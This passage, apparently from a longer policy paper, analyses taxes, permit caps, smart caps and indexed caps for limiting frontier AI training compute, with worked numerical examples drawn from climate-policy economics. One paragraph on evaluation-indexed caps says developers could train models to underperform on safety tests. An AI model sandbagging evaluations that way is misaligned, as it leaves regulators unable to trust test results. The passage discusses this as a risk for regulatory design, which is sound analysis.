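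In the running example, a tax that follows expected marginal damage is the rule for g = 0. It is better than both the ordinary tax and the fixed cap if φ is between −0.125 and 0.5. The ordinary tax is best below that range and the fixed cap above it. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Quantities with Prices* that price-responsive supply is more efficient than a pure tax or cap when compliance costs are uncertain. In this example, that holds for a supply curve that follows marginal damage only if φ is between −0.125 and 0.5.

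### Price ceilings

Permit markets often use a price ceiling, which is simpler than a continuous rule. Once the permit price reaches a set level, the government sells extra permits to anyone who wants them. Politicians like price ceilings because they limit the cost to firms, and economists have defended them because a very high price suggests that the cap is too tight.

Suppose the regulator adds a price ceiling of 45 to the cap of 30 units. When θ is +10, the permit price would rise to 50 without the ceiling, so developers buy 2.5 extra permits at 45 and activity reaches 32.5. If value and danger are unrelated, the ideal level of activity is 34, and the ceiling reduces the loss from 20 to 2.8. If φ is 0.8, the ideal is only 30.8, so the ceiling adds about three times as many permits as are needed and raises the loss from 0.8 to 3.6. If φ is 1.2, the ideal is 29.2, so the ceiling adds permits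 when the regulator should be withdrawing them, and the loss rises from 0.8 to 13.6.

A regulator can also choose the price ceiling and the number of permits together. Stranlund (2009), in *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading*, works out the best combination when cost and damage shocks are uncorrelated. The regulator should issue fewer permits than under a pure cap. It should set the ceiling above the best pure tax if marginal damage rises with activity, and equal to that tax if marginal damage is flat.

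In the running example with independent shocks, the best combination is 26 permits and a price ceiling of 42, which gives the ideal level of activity whether θ is +10 or −10. But if φ is really 0.8, the same design has an expected loss of 12.8, sixteen times the fixed cap's loss. The regulator should instead issue 29.2 permits and set the ceiling at 48.4. When φ is above 1, no ceiling helps, because a ceiling can only loosen the cap when the price is high.

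Stranlund (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies*, later found that when cost and damage uncertainty are correlated, constant marginal damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to be optimal. The formula for the ideal rule shows why. Developers respond too strongly to a fixed tax if marginal damage is constant and φ is 0.3, but a fixed tax is ideal if marginal damage rises and φ is exactly −b/f.

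Positive correlation is therefore a reason to set a ceiling high, or to limit how many permits the government will sell at that price. Stranlund notes that some American climate policy proposals had ceilings of $7 to $10 a ton, which the market would probably have reached, while Stavins favored one so high that firms would hardly ever use it. Others proposed a limited reserve of extra permits. In the example with a ceiling of 45 and a φ of 0.8, a reserve of 0.8 permits would run out at once when θ was +10, and the price would rise past the ceiling to 48.4, the ideal level.

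### The smart cap

Karp and Traeger (2025), in *Smart Cap*, propose making the whole supply of permits respond to the price without the government buying or selling any. The regulator hands out or auctions a fixed number of certificates and announces a conversion function, which sets how much compute each certificate allows at each certificate price. Developers trade the certificates, and the final price determines how much compute they may use.

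For example, the regulator might issue 30 certificates, each allowing one unit of compute if the certificate price is 40, as expected. If φ is 0.8 and θ is +10, the certificate price rises to about 49.7, and each certificate then allows about 1.027 units. Total activity is 30.8 units, and developers pay 48.4 per unit, as the ideal rule requires.

Karp and Traeger developed the idea for carbon dioxide. In their baseline, the ideal cap still expands when the price rises, but by less than the marginal damage curve implies. With more convex damage and their preferred estimate of how slowly firms adopt innovations, the ideal cap shrinks as the price rises.

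They also suggest versions that would change existing markets less. The regulator could set this year's cap from last year's closing price, or set the size of each auction from the price at the previous one. Developers would keep trading ordinary permits, but permits already sold would not adjust to new prices, so later auctions would have to adjust more. Either version might suit an AI scheme that auctioned permits, as Plan A would, though a year's delay is long when AI capability changes so fast.

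A responsive cap also lets one developer's caution change total activity. Under a fixed cap, rivals use the permits a cautious developer gives up, so the total stays the same. Under the rule for φ = 0, the permit price falls and the supply shrinks, so giving up one unit reduces the total by 0.8 units. Under the rule for φ = 0.8, the total falls by 0.16 units, and under a rule for a φ above 1, it rises slightly. Karp and Traeger count this reward for voluntary restraint among the advantages of a smart cap, but most of it disappears when φ is high.

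The design works best when no buyer is large enough to move the price. Frontier AI has few developers, and each would know that buying less compute lowers the price it pays for the rest. Under the rule for φ = 0, four identical developers that had to buy all their permits would use about 28.6 units instead of 30 when θ is zero, and a single developer would use 25. Karp and Traeger show that a regulator can correct for a single dominant buyer with a steeper conversion function. If the cap tightens as the price rises, the incentive reverses and a dominant buyer uses too much. A rich developer might then bid up the price to shrink the supply available to its rivals.

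### Caps indexed to public data

The regulator could instead tie the cap to something it can observe outside the permit market. When the United States phased lead out of gasoline, it limited the grams of lead in each gallon, so the total lead allowed rose and fell with gasoline production. In *Indexed Regulation*, Newell and Pizer (2008) work out when an indexed cap like this improves on a fixed one.

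In their more flexible version, the regulator chooses the average cap and its response to the index separately. For each unit by which the index exceeds its forecast, the cap should rise by

cov(x, θ)/(var(x)(f + b)),

where x is the index. The first part, cov(x, θ)/var(x), is the average rise in θ that accompanies a unit rise in the index. The gain over a fixed cap is proportional to the square of the correlation between x and θ, so an index with a correlation of 0.5 captures only a quarter of the possible gain. A useless index does no harm, because the regulator then gives it no weight.

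It is harder for an indexed cap of this kind to do better than a tax. When cost and damage shocks are independent, it does so only if the squared correlation between x and θ exceeds 1 − (b/f)². In the running example, the correlation must be above about 0.97.

Newell and Pizer's formula leaves out correlated damage, but they note in a footnote that there is reason to prefer a fixed cap when the index rises with the benefits of abatement. The formula is easy to extend to this case. If a one-unit rise in the index comes with 10 more in value and 8 more in harm per unit of compute, the cap should rise by only (10 − 8)/2.5 = 0.8 units. If harm rises by more than value, the cap should tighten as the index rises.

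Most real indexed policies are cruder and set the cap in proportion to the index. Newell and Pizer find that such a cap beats a fixed one only if the index does not vary too much, as measured by its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its average). This must be less than about twice the ideal quantity's coefficient of variation, multiplied by the correlation between the index and the cost shock. Above that threshold, the cap overshoots by so much that a fixed cap would do better.

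That condition is hard to meet when φ is high. With a φ of 0.8, the ideal amount of compute varies by only 2.7 percent around its average, so even a perfectly correlated index must vary by less than about 5.3 percent. A cap proportional to AI companies' revenue would almost certainly fail, because forecasts of that revenue are off by much more than that.

Indexing does not always help, even for carbon dioxide, on which regulators have decades of data. Newell and Pizer's estimates imply that, for modest cuts, a cap proportional to GDP would be better than a fixed cap in the United States, China and South Korea but worse in Japan and France. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Price versus Quantities versus Indexed Quantities*, likewise find that indexing helps in the United States and most of the emerging economies they study but not in Europe or Japan. In all seven of their regions, a tax was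 better than either kind of cap.

### Which index could serve for AI

**Compute use** reveals nothing new under a binding cap, because developers use all their permits. Under a tax, compute use reveals θ, so the regulator could let the tax rate rise with total compute. The ideal increase per unit of compute is (b + fφ)/(1 − φ), which is 0.5 when φ is zero and 10.5 when φ is 0.8. Karp and Traeger consider such a tax impractical for carbon because nobody knows total emissions while firms are still deciding how much to emit. Large training runs may be easier to meter, but developers could move some of them abroad or record training as ordinary use of a finished model.

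A tax rate tied to total compute use could also move in the wrong direction. When demand for capability is inelastic, an advance in algorithms reduces total compute use, so the rate would fall just as the harm from each unit of compute was rising.

**Evaluation results** are direct evidence of danger. If tests showed that each unit of compute did 8 more in harm than expected and was worth no more than expected, the cap should fall by 8/2.5 = 3.2 units. Koh and Sanguanmoo's moving limit responds to this kind of evidence, but a formula can't convert test scores into harm without a good deal of judgment.

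Developers would also have reason to keep the scores low. They could train models to do badly on the tests, delay submitting their strongest models, or stop looking for dangerous skills whose discovery might tighten the cap. The incentive would be strongest for the leading developer, because its results would affect the index most and it would need the most permits. Newell and Pizer raise a similar concern about industry-level caps, where firms may increase output to gain extra permits. A regulator would probably need its own evaluators, private tests and access to models before release.

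A regulator could use **an efficiency index** to adjust a compute cap as algorithms improve. To hold capability at a planned level, it should halve the compute each permit allows when efficiency doubles. Unlike the permit price, the index doesn't depend on whether demand for capability is elastic.

Progress is hard to measure. If a regulator relied on Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain in a year and divided the compute allowance by ten, but the true gain was threefold, developers could reach only 30 percent of the planned capability. If the true gain was thirtyfold, they could reach three times the planned level. Developers could also make progress look slower by keeping their best methods secret or withholding models from the benchmarks used in the index.

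Carlén and Hernandez (2013), in *Indexing European Carbon Taxes to the EU ETS Permit Price*, study a system that caps some emitters and taxes the rest at a rate tied to the permit price. They find that this link is more valuable when the two groups' cost shocks are more strongly correlated. An AI regulator could similarly cap the largest developers and tie the tax on smaller ones to the permit price, since a better algorithm would probably raise the value of compute for both.

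### When the permit price moves for another reason

A price-responsive rule works only if a given change in the price usually means the same thing. The rule can go wrong during a chip shortage, which lowers the permit price without changing the harm each unit of compute does.

Suppose the regulator has adopted the rule for φ = 0.8 because it expects most surprises to come from algorithms. A chip shortage then lowers θ by 10. Activity should ideally fall from 30 to 26 units, since compute now costs more and is just as dangerous. But the rule would cut it only to 29.2, the right level if harm per unit had fallen by 8. This insufficient cut causes a loss of 12.8.

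The error is worse if the rule tightens the cap when the price rises. The regulator might adopt such a rule if surprises about algorithms have a φ of 1.6. The shortage would then cause the rule to raise activity to 32.4 units, although the ideal was 26. The loss would be 51.2, compared with 20 under a fixed cap.

If the regulator can't tell the causes apart, it should use the overall φ, which is 0.4 in the earlier example where algorithms account for a quarter of the cost variance and chips for the rest. The resulting rule has an expected loss of 9.6, compared with 16.8 under the cap and 18.05 under the tax, but it loosens the cap after an advance in algorithms, when it should tighten it, and responds too little to a change in chip costs.

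Public data on chip prices could solve much of this problem. The regulator could write the rule so that a rise of 10 in the cost of chips per unit of compute cuts the cap by 4 units and lowers the expected permit price from 40 to 38. Any remaining movement in the permit price would then come from algorithms, and the rule for 1.6 would handle it correctly. The expected loss in this example would fall from 9.6 to zero. The correction would fail if chipmakers responded to a shortage with waiting lists instead of higher prices, because the permit price would fall while the published price of chips stayed the same.

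Karp and Traeger likewise recommend tying the cap directly to GDP, since everyone can observe a recession, and using the permit price to infer what only firms know. The 2008 recession reduced European firms' need for carbon permits and contributed to low permit prices that had little to do with better technology.

Some price movements have no public explanation. Developers may hoard permits because they expect a stricter cap next year, or sell them because they expect the government to abolish the scheme. In either case the price changes even though another unit of compute is worth the same to them today. A new market for compute permits would have no history to help the regulator recognize these episodes. Starting with a rule that moves the cap only slightly would be safer, even if the best estimate of φ supports a stronger response.

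## Where the result weakens or fails

The covariance formula assumes that shocks shift the two curves without tilting them, that the curves are straight, that the regulator can estimate φ, and that nobody evades a cap. None of these assumptions is quite true of AI. Uncertain slopes and evasion mostly change how much the choice between a tax and a cap matters, although they can change which is better when the two are close. Rare disasters are a bigger problem because they can determine φ without appearing in the data.

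Activity, E, is still the compute developers use in a year to train frontier models. In the running example, the planned level is 30 units, f is 2, b is 0.5, and θ is +10 or −10.

### Uncertain slopes

A regulator may not know how strongly developers respond to a given surprise. Weitzman dealt with this in a second footnote. Let a cost shock of θ change activity under a tax by uθ/f, where u averages 1 and has variance δ². If u is unrelated to the other shocks, his formula keeps its form with b(1 + δ²) in place of b. Adding the covariance term, a tax beats a cap if and only if

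(1 + δ²)b/f < 1 − 2φ.

Uncertainty about the response favors caps. If u is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, developers add 2.5 or 7.5 units when θ is +10, rather than always 5. The average response is the same, but because marginal damage rises, the large swings add more damage than the small ones save. The effect is small when the damage curve is fairly flat. With independent shocks, the tax's advantage falls from 18.75 to 17.2, and the value of φ at which the instruments tie falls from 0.375 to 0.34. If b/f were 0.9, the same uncertainty would make a cap better.

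Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes and quotas for a stock pollutant with multiplicative uncertainty*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model the slope is the only uncertain part of the cost curve, which pivots around the point of zero activity instead of the planned level. A surprise then changes the value of the thirtieth unit as well as the strength of the response. When harm lasts for only one period, a tax wins if and only if

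b/f < [E(1/u) − 1]/var(u).

When surprises are small and symmetric, the right side is close to 1, which gives the slope rule. The right side rises as the surprises get larger. If u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6, the right side is 1.29, so a tax can be better than a cap even when marginal damage is steeper than marginal abatement cost. If the distribution of u has a long right tail, a small amount of uncertainty favors the cap, but a large amount favors the tax.

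Some of that advantage comes from assuming that developers use every permit. At u = 0.4, developers in the running example would want only 20 units even if permits were free, so a cap of 30 would not make them use 30.

Hoel and Karp left out correlated damage, but it is easy to add. Let u be 7/6 or 5/6, so that a tax of 40 again leads to 35 or 25 units. With the best tax and the best cap in each case, the tax is 18.9 better if damage is unrelated to u, while the cap is 20.5 better if marginal damage is 8 higher when u is high and 8 lower when u is low. When the whole curve shifts, the figures are 18.75 and 21.25, so correlation matters about as much when the curve tilts as when it shifts.

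Correlation had no effect on the best tax rate when slopes were known, but it does when they are uncertain. Chavez and Stranlund (2008), in *A Note on Emissions Taxes and Incomplete Information*, show that the best tax then generally differs from expected marginal damage. It is higher if developers respond most strongly when damage is high. In the example with correlated damage, the best tax is 41.4, while expected marginal damage at that rate is 39.7. The best rate can also differ between firms if the regulator can tell from their visible characteristics how they are likely to respond.

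The intercept and slope of the cost curve may also move together. Horan and Shortle (2021), in *The Song Remains Not the Same*, give theoretical reasons to expect this and numerical examples in which it causes the slope rule to give the wrong instrument. They credit the economist James Malcomson with first noticing the problem. The problem could easily arise in AI, since an advance that makes compute more valuable may also open up new uses for it, which would make developers respond more strongly.

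For example, let b be 1.8, so that the slopes are nearly equal, and let u be 0.5 or 1.5 as before. If u is unrelated to θ, the cap is better by 3.1. But if u is 1.5 whenever θ is +10 and 0.5 whenever it is −10, the tax is better by 6.4, provided the regulator raises it from 40 to about 44. If the tax stayed at 40, developers would use 32.5 units on average.

As in the original result, the value of a tax in all these versions falls by the average product of the damage surprise and the change in activity the tax allows. Uncertain slopes make that change harder to predict, but a regulator still has to ask whether activity tends to rise when compute is unusually harmful.

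For carbon dioxide, Hoel and Karp find that a tax is better whether the intercept or the slope is uncertain. With a low estimate of climate damage, choosing the tax is worth about $450 billion in 1990 dollars if the slope is uncertain, but at most $166 million if only the intercept is uncertain and emissions vary by a similar amount.

When the slope is uncertain, the choice between a tax and a cap also depends on the size of the existing stock. If doubling atmospheric carbon would cost 30 percent of world output, which is an extreme assumption, a cap becomes better than a tax once the stock passes about 1,350 billion tons, compared with 800 billion in 1990. If harm from AI accumulates, the better instrument could likewise change as the stock of capability grows.

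### Surprises too large for straight lines

Weitzman assumed that cost uncertainty was small enough for straight lines to approximate the true curves. Uncertainty about AI efficiency is large, because a regulator's forecast for a single year could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

In the earlier example with a compute limit and a demand elasticity of 2, a 1 percent surprise in efficiency gave a φ of 1.6. If efficiency instead doubles or halves with equal chance, φ is about 2.1. More importantly, doubling efficiency raises marginal damage at 30 units from 40 to 160, while halving it lowers marginal damage only to 10. The average is 85, more than twice the original 40. The regulator should therefore plan for much less than 30 units under either instrument, and this correction may matter more than the choice between them.

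The formula also somewhat understates how well caps perform when demand for compute might collapse, because a cap doesn't bind if developers want less than it allows. If θ is either +50 or −50 and the shocks are independent, the formula puts the tax's advantage at about 469. But when θ is −50, developers want only 25 units even at a permit price of zero. That is below the cap of 30, so the tax's true advantage is about 359.

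### Rare disasters

The worst harms from AI may be both very unlikely and very large. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that marginal damage jumps by 1,000, perhaps because an advance lets models help design a pandemic virus. This chance adds 10 to average marginal damage. To keep the average at 25 + 0.5E, we set marginal damage at 15 + 0.5E in ordinary years and 1,015 + 0.5E in a disaster.

If the jump is independent of θ, the tax is better by 18.75, as before. If the jump happens only when θ is +10, the covariance is 0.01 × 1,000 × 10 = 100. The variance of θ is also 100, so φ is 1 and the cap is better by 31.25. Yet the correlation coefficient is only about 0.10, because nearly all surprises in value occur without a disaster.

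The table shows what happens if disasters come with high value only some of the time.

| Share of disasters that come when θ is +10 | φ | Correlation coefficient | Advantage of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | −0.5 | −0.05 | 43.75 |
| 50 percent | 0 | 0 | 18.75 |
| 69 percent | 0.375 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 75 percent | 0.5 | 0.05 | −6.25 |
| 100 percent | 1 | 0.10 | −31.25 |

If three out of four disasters happen when compute is unexpectedly valuable, φ reaches ½ and the tax can't outperform the cap at any ratio of slopes. The correlation coefficient is then 0.05, which most analysts would treat as zero.

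The coefficient is so low because the possibility of disaster makes the standard deviation of damage very large. With ordinary damage shocks of +8 or −8, a coefficient of 0.10 would give a φ of only 0.08, and the tax would be better than the cap by 14.7. The choice between them depends on how much extra harm comes with extra activity, and a few cases where cost and damage are both extreme can account for nearly all of that harm.

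Years without a disaster would also mislead the regulator. When disasters happen only at high values of θ, the tax does about 18 better than the cap in an average year without a disaster, but about 4,900 worse in a year with one. There is a 61 percent chance that 50 regulatory periods would pass without a disaster. The damage surprise would then be −10 in every period, so the data would show no correlation.

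Studying only everyday incidents could even lead a regulator to choose a tax with some confidence when a tax is the wrong choice. If models that misbehave in small ways are also less useful, everyday surprises might have a φ of −0.3. Covariances add, so if disasters contribute +1, the overall φ is 0.7.

None of this depends on a threshold, since the jump raises the harm from every unit equally. This differs from the familiar argument for a cap where damage rises abruptly, which *Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer, 2003) describes for the climate.

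The threshold argument works only if the regulator knows roughly where the threshold is. If a disaster would cause 40,000 in harm and its threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and 1,000 units, each further unit adds 40 to expected harm. The expected marginal damage curve is then flat, which favors a tax unless φ is above ½. If the threshold is instead known to lie between 30 and 40 units, each unit in that range adds 4,000, and a cap of 30 is clearly right. Nobody can yet locate a threshold for losing control of AI that precisely, so the correlation argument for a cap may be stronger than the threshold argument.

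### When the covariance is impossible to estimate

Even with perfect records, a regulator would need about 400 periods to distinguish the disaster example's φ of 1 from zero. Fat tails make this harder. A distribution has a fat tail if the chance of an outcome larger than x falls only as a power of x, x^(−k). Its average is finite only if k is above 1, and its variance only if k is above 2.

If damage has a fat tail with k between 1 and 2, and θ is still ±10, then φ exists but the correlation coefficient is undefined. Estimates of φ converge slowly because the largest disaster in the record outweighs all the other observations combined. With k at 1.2, the regulator would need roughly 64 times as many observations to halve the error.

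If value also has a fat tail, the covariance may not exist. When k is 1.5 for both value and damage and their extremes coincide, each has a finite average, but the probability that their product exceeds x falls only as x^(−0.75), so the average product is infinite. The variance of θ is also infinite, so φ is a ratio of two infinite quantities and is undefined.

If losses are finite, because people cannot lose more than everything they have, the covariance is restored, but its size depends on the value the regulator puts on the worst case. In the example where disasters come only with high value, increasing the jump from 250 to 4,000 raises φ from 0.25 to 4, and estimates of AI risk easily differ by that much.

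Larger jumps also raise average harm. At a jump of 8,500, the expected harm from even the first unit of compute would equal its value, so the regulator should prohibit frontier training. Either a very high tax or a cap of zero would do that, so φ would no longer matter much.

### Choosing without knowing φ

Suppose a regulator has to choose a policy without being able to estimate φ, and thinks that φ could be −0.4, 0.2 or 0.8. In the running example, a fixed cap gives an expected net benefit of 1,125 whatever φ is, because activity never changes. The tax gives 1,143.75 − 50φ. The last column of the table is for a cap that releases about 0.24 extra permits for each unit rise in the permit price and withdraws the same number for each unit fall, which is the ideal rule when φ is 0.6.

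| φ | Tax | Fixed cap | Flexible cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1,163.75 | 1,125 | 1,144.2 |
| 0.2 | 1,133.75 | 1,125 | 1,134.6 |
| 0.8 | 1,103.75 | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| Average | 1,133.75 | 1,125 | 1,134.6 |

**Expected value.** If the three values of φ are equally likely, the tax is better than the fixed cap by 8.75 on average. One objection is that the regulator invented these probabilities. If it raised the chance that φ is 0.8 from one third to just over one half, and split the rest equally between the other two values, it would choose the cap.

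A regulator that wants the best worst-case result chooses the fixed cap, because the tax could give as little as 1,103.75. The same reasoning underlies Kang's case for quantity limits and, in a different model, Koh and Sanguanmoo's hard limit on each developer. The objection to Kang's result also applies here, because an unlikely value of φ can decide the choice. If the regulator could rule out values of φ above 0.3, the same approach would favor the tax.

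The result also depends on how bad the worst case can be. When marginal damage is flat and averages 40, the tax has a better worst case than the cap if the regulator is sure that marginal damage will stay between 35 and 45. Kang finds something similar in the model of individual users. If the regulator can bound how much each unit of a beneficial good helps other people, the best policy is a two-tier subsidy, which becomes a pure quantity floor only when the upper bound is high enough.

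A regulator could instead minimize its greatest regret, meaning the most it could lose by picking the wrong instrument. The greatest regret is 21.25 for the tax and 38.75 for the fixed cap, so this version of caution favors the tax. A regulator that wants to prepare for the worst therefore also has to specify how it defines the worst.

A satisficing regulator sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the policy that achieves it over the widest range of φ. Ben-Haim (2012) compares worst-case reasoning with info-gap theory, a formal version of satisficing that measures how wrong an estimate can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable. If the minimum is 1,100, the fixed cap meets it for every φ, but the tax meets it only if φ is at most 0.875. If the minimum is 1,130, the fixed cap never meets it, and the tax does if φ is at most 0.275. The regulator's choice of minimum therefore determines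 which policy it picks, and there may be no good reason for any particular minimum.

Researchers on climate policy have tried to combine these approaches. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, define robustness as trading a little expected performance for much better results in the worst cases. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compare robust strategies with expected-value and precautionary ones in a simple model of a lake that can suddenly be ruined when pollution reaches an unknown level. They favor robust strategies under certain conditions, including deep uncertainty about potentially catastrophic effects.

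In the running example, the flexible cap has a slightly higher average than the tax and the same worst result as the fixed cap, so choosing it sacrifices nothing on either measure. It also reaches 1,130 for any φ up to about 0.49, a wider range than the tax's. The main danger is that φ is above 0.8, where the fixed cap is better, and rare disasters could easily raise φ to that level.

### Caps and taxes that leak

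The formula also assumes that a cap fixes activity, but developers might train models in secret or in countries outside the scheme. Suppose that half of them, with half of the demand for compute, escape both the tax and the cap. They add compute until another unit is worth nothing to them, so they use 25 units on average. For the remaining developers, the best tax is then 44.4 and the best cap is 13.9. Total activity averages 38.9 under either one, instead of 30.

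When θ is +10, the evaders add 2.5 units under either instrument. The cap holds the compliant half steady, so the total rises by 2.5. Under the tax, the compliant developers add another 2.5, so the total rises by 5. Evasion halves the difference between the two instruments.

*Prices vs. quantities with incomplete enforcement* (Montero, 1999) extended Weitzman's analysis to firms that cheat and found that imperfect enforcement improves caps relative to taxes. In Montero's *Markets for Environmental Protection* (2004), the key number is γ, the share of potential cheats who comply at any time. Each period, the regulator inspects some of the firms that claim to comply, and any it catches cheating must comply in the next period. If it inspects half of the firms that claim to comply, γ is one third.

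More firms cheat under a cap when compliance is unexpectedly costly, so the cap gives way just when it is tightest. This makes it behave partly like a tax. With correlated damage added to Montero's formula, the advantage of the tax is

Δ = γσ²[f(1 − 2φ) − (2 − γ)b]/(2f²).

The same formula applies to the example with a fixed share of evaders, where γ is the share of developers who comply.

| Share complying (γ) | Advantage of the tax if φ is 0 | Advantage of the tax if φ is 0.8 | φ at which they tie |
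|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 18.75 | −21.25 | 0.375 |
| 75 percent | 12.9 | −17.1 | 0.34 |
| 50 percent | 7.8 | −12.2 | 0.31 |
| 25 percent | 3.5 | −6.5 | 0.28 |

Evasion shrinks the tax's advantage when φ is zero faster than it shrinks the cap's advantage when φ is high. Evasion of a cap is therefore a poor reason to prefer a tax that is just as easy to evade. It would be a good reason if taxes were much harder to evade, but the regulator has to know how much compute each developer uses to enforce either instrument.

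Montero notes that governments have mostly used permit markets for large fixed sources such as power plants, whose emissions they can monitor closely. The largest AI data centers are similar in that respect. For smaller sources in Santiago, Chile, the regulator instead inspected about 600 sources once a year and based their permits on the most their equipment could emit. An AI regulator could likewise count a developer's chips instead of metering its training runs. But developers could then run the same chips for more hours when compute was valuable, so their compute use could still rise despite the cap.

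Developers can also get around a compute cap legally by getting more out of each unit, and a high permit price rewards them for doing so. Storrøsten (2014) argues in *Prices vs. Quantities with Endogenous Cost Structure* that taxes and caps cannot be ranked by the slopes alone when firms choose their technology in response to policy. If a permit price of 50 led developers to find efficiency gains equal to one extra unit, a cap of 30 would in effect allow 31. With a φ of 0.8, that would be close to the ideal of 30.8. With a φ of 1.2, the ideal would be 29.2, and the regulator would have to withdraw permits just to keep effective compute at 30.
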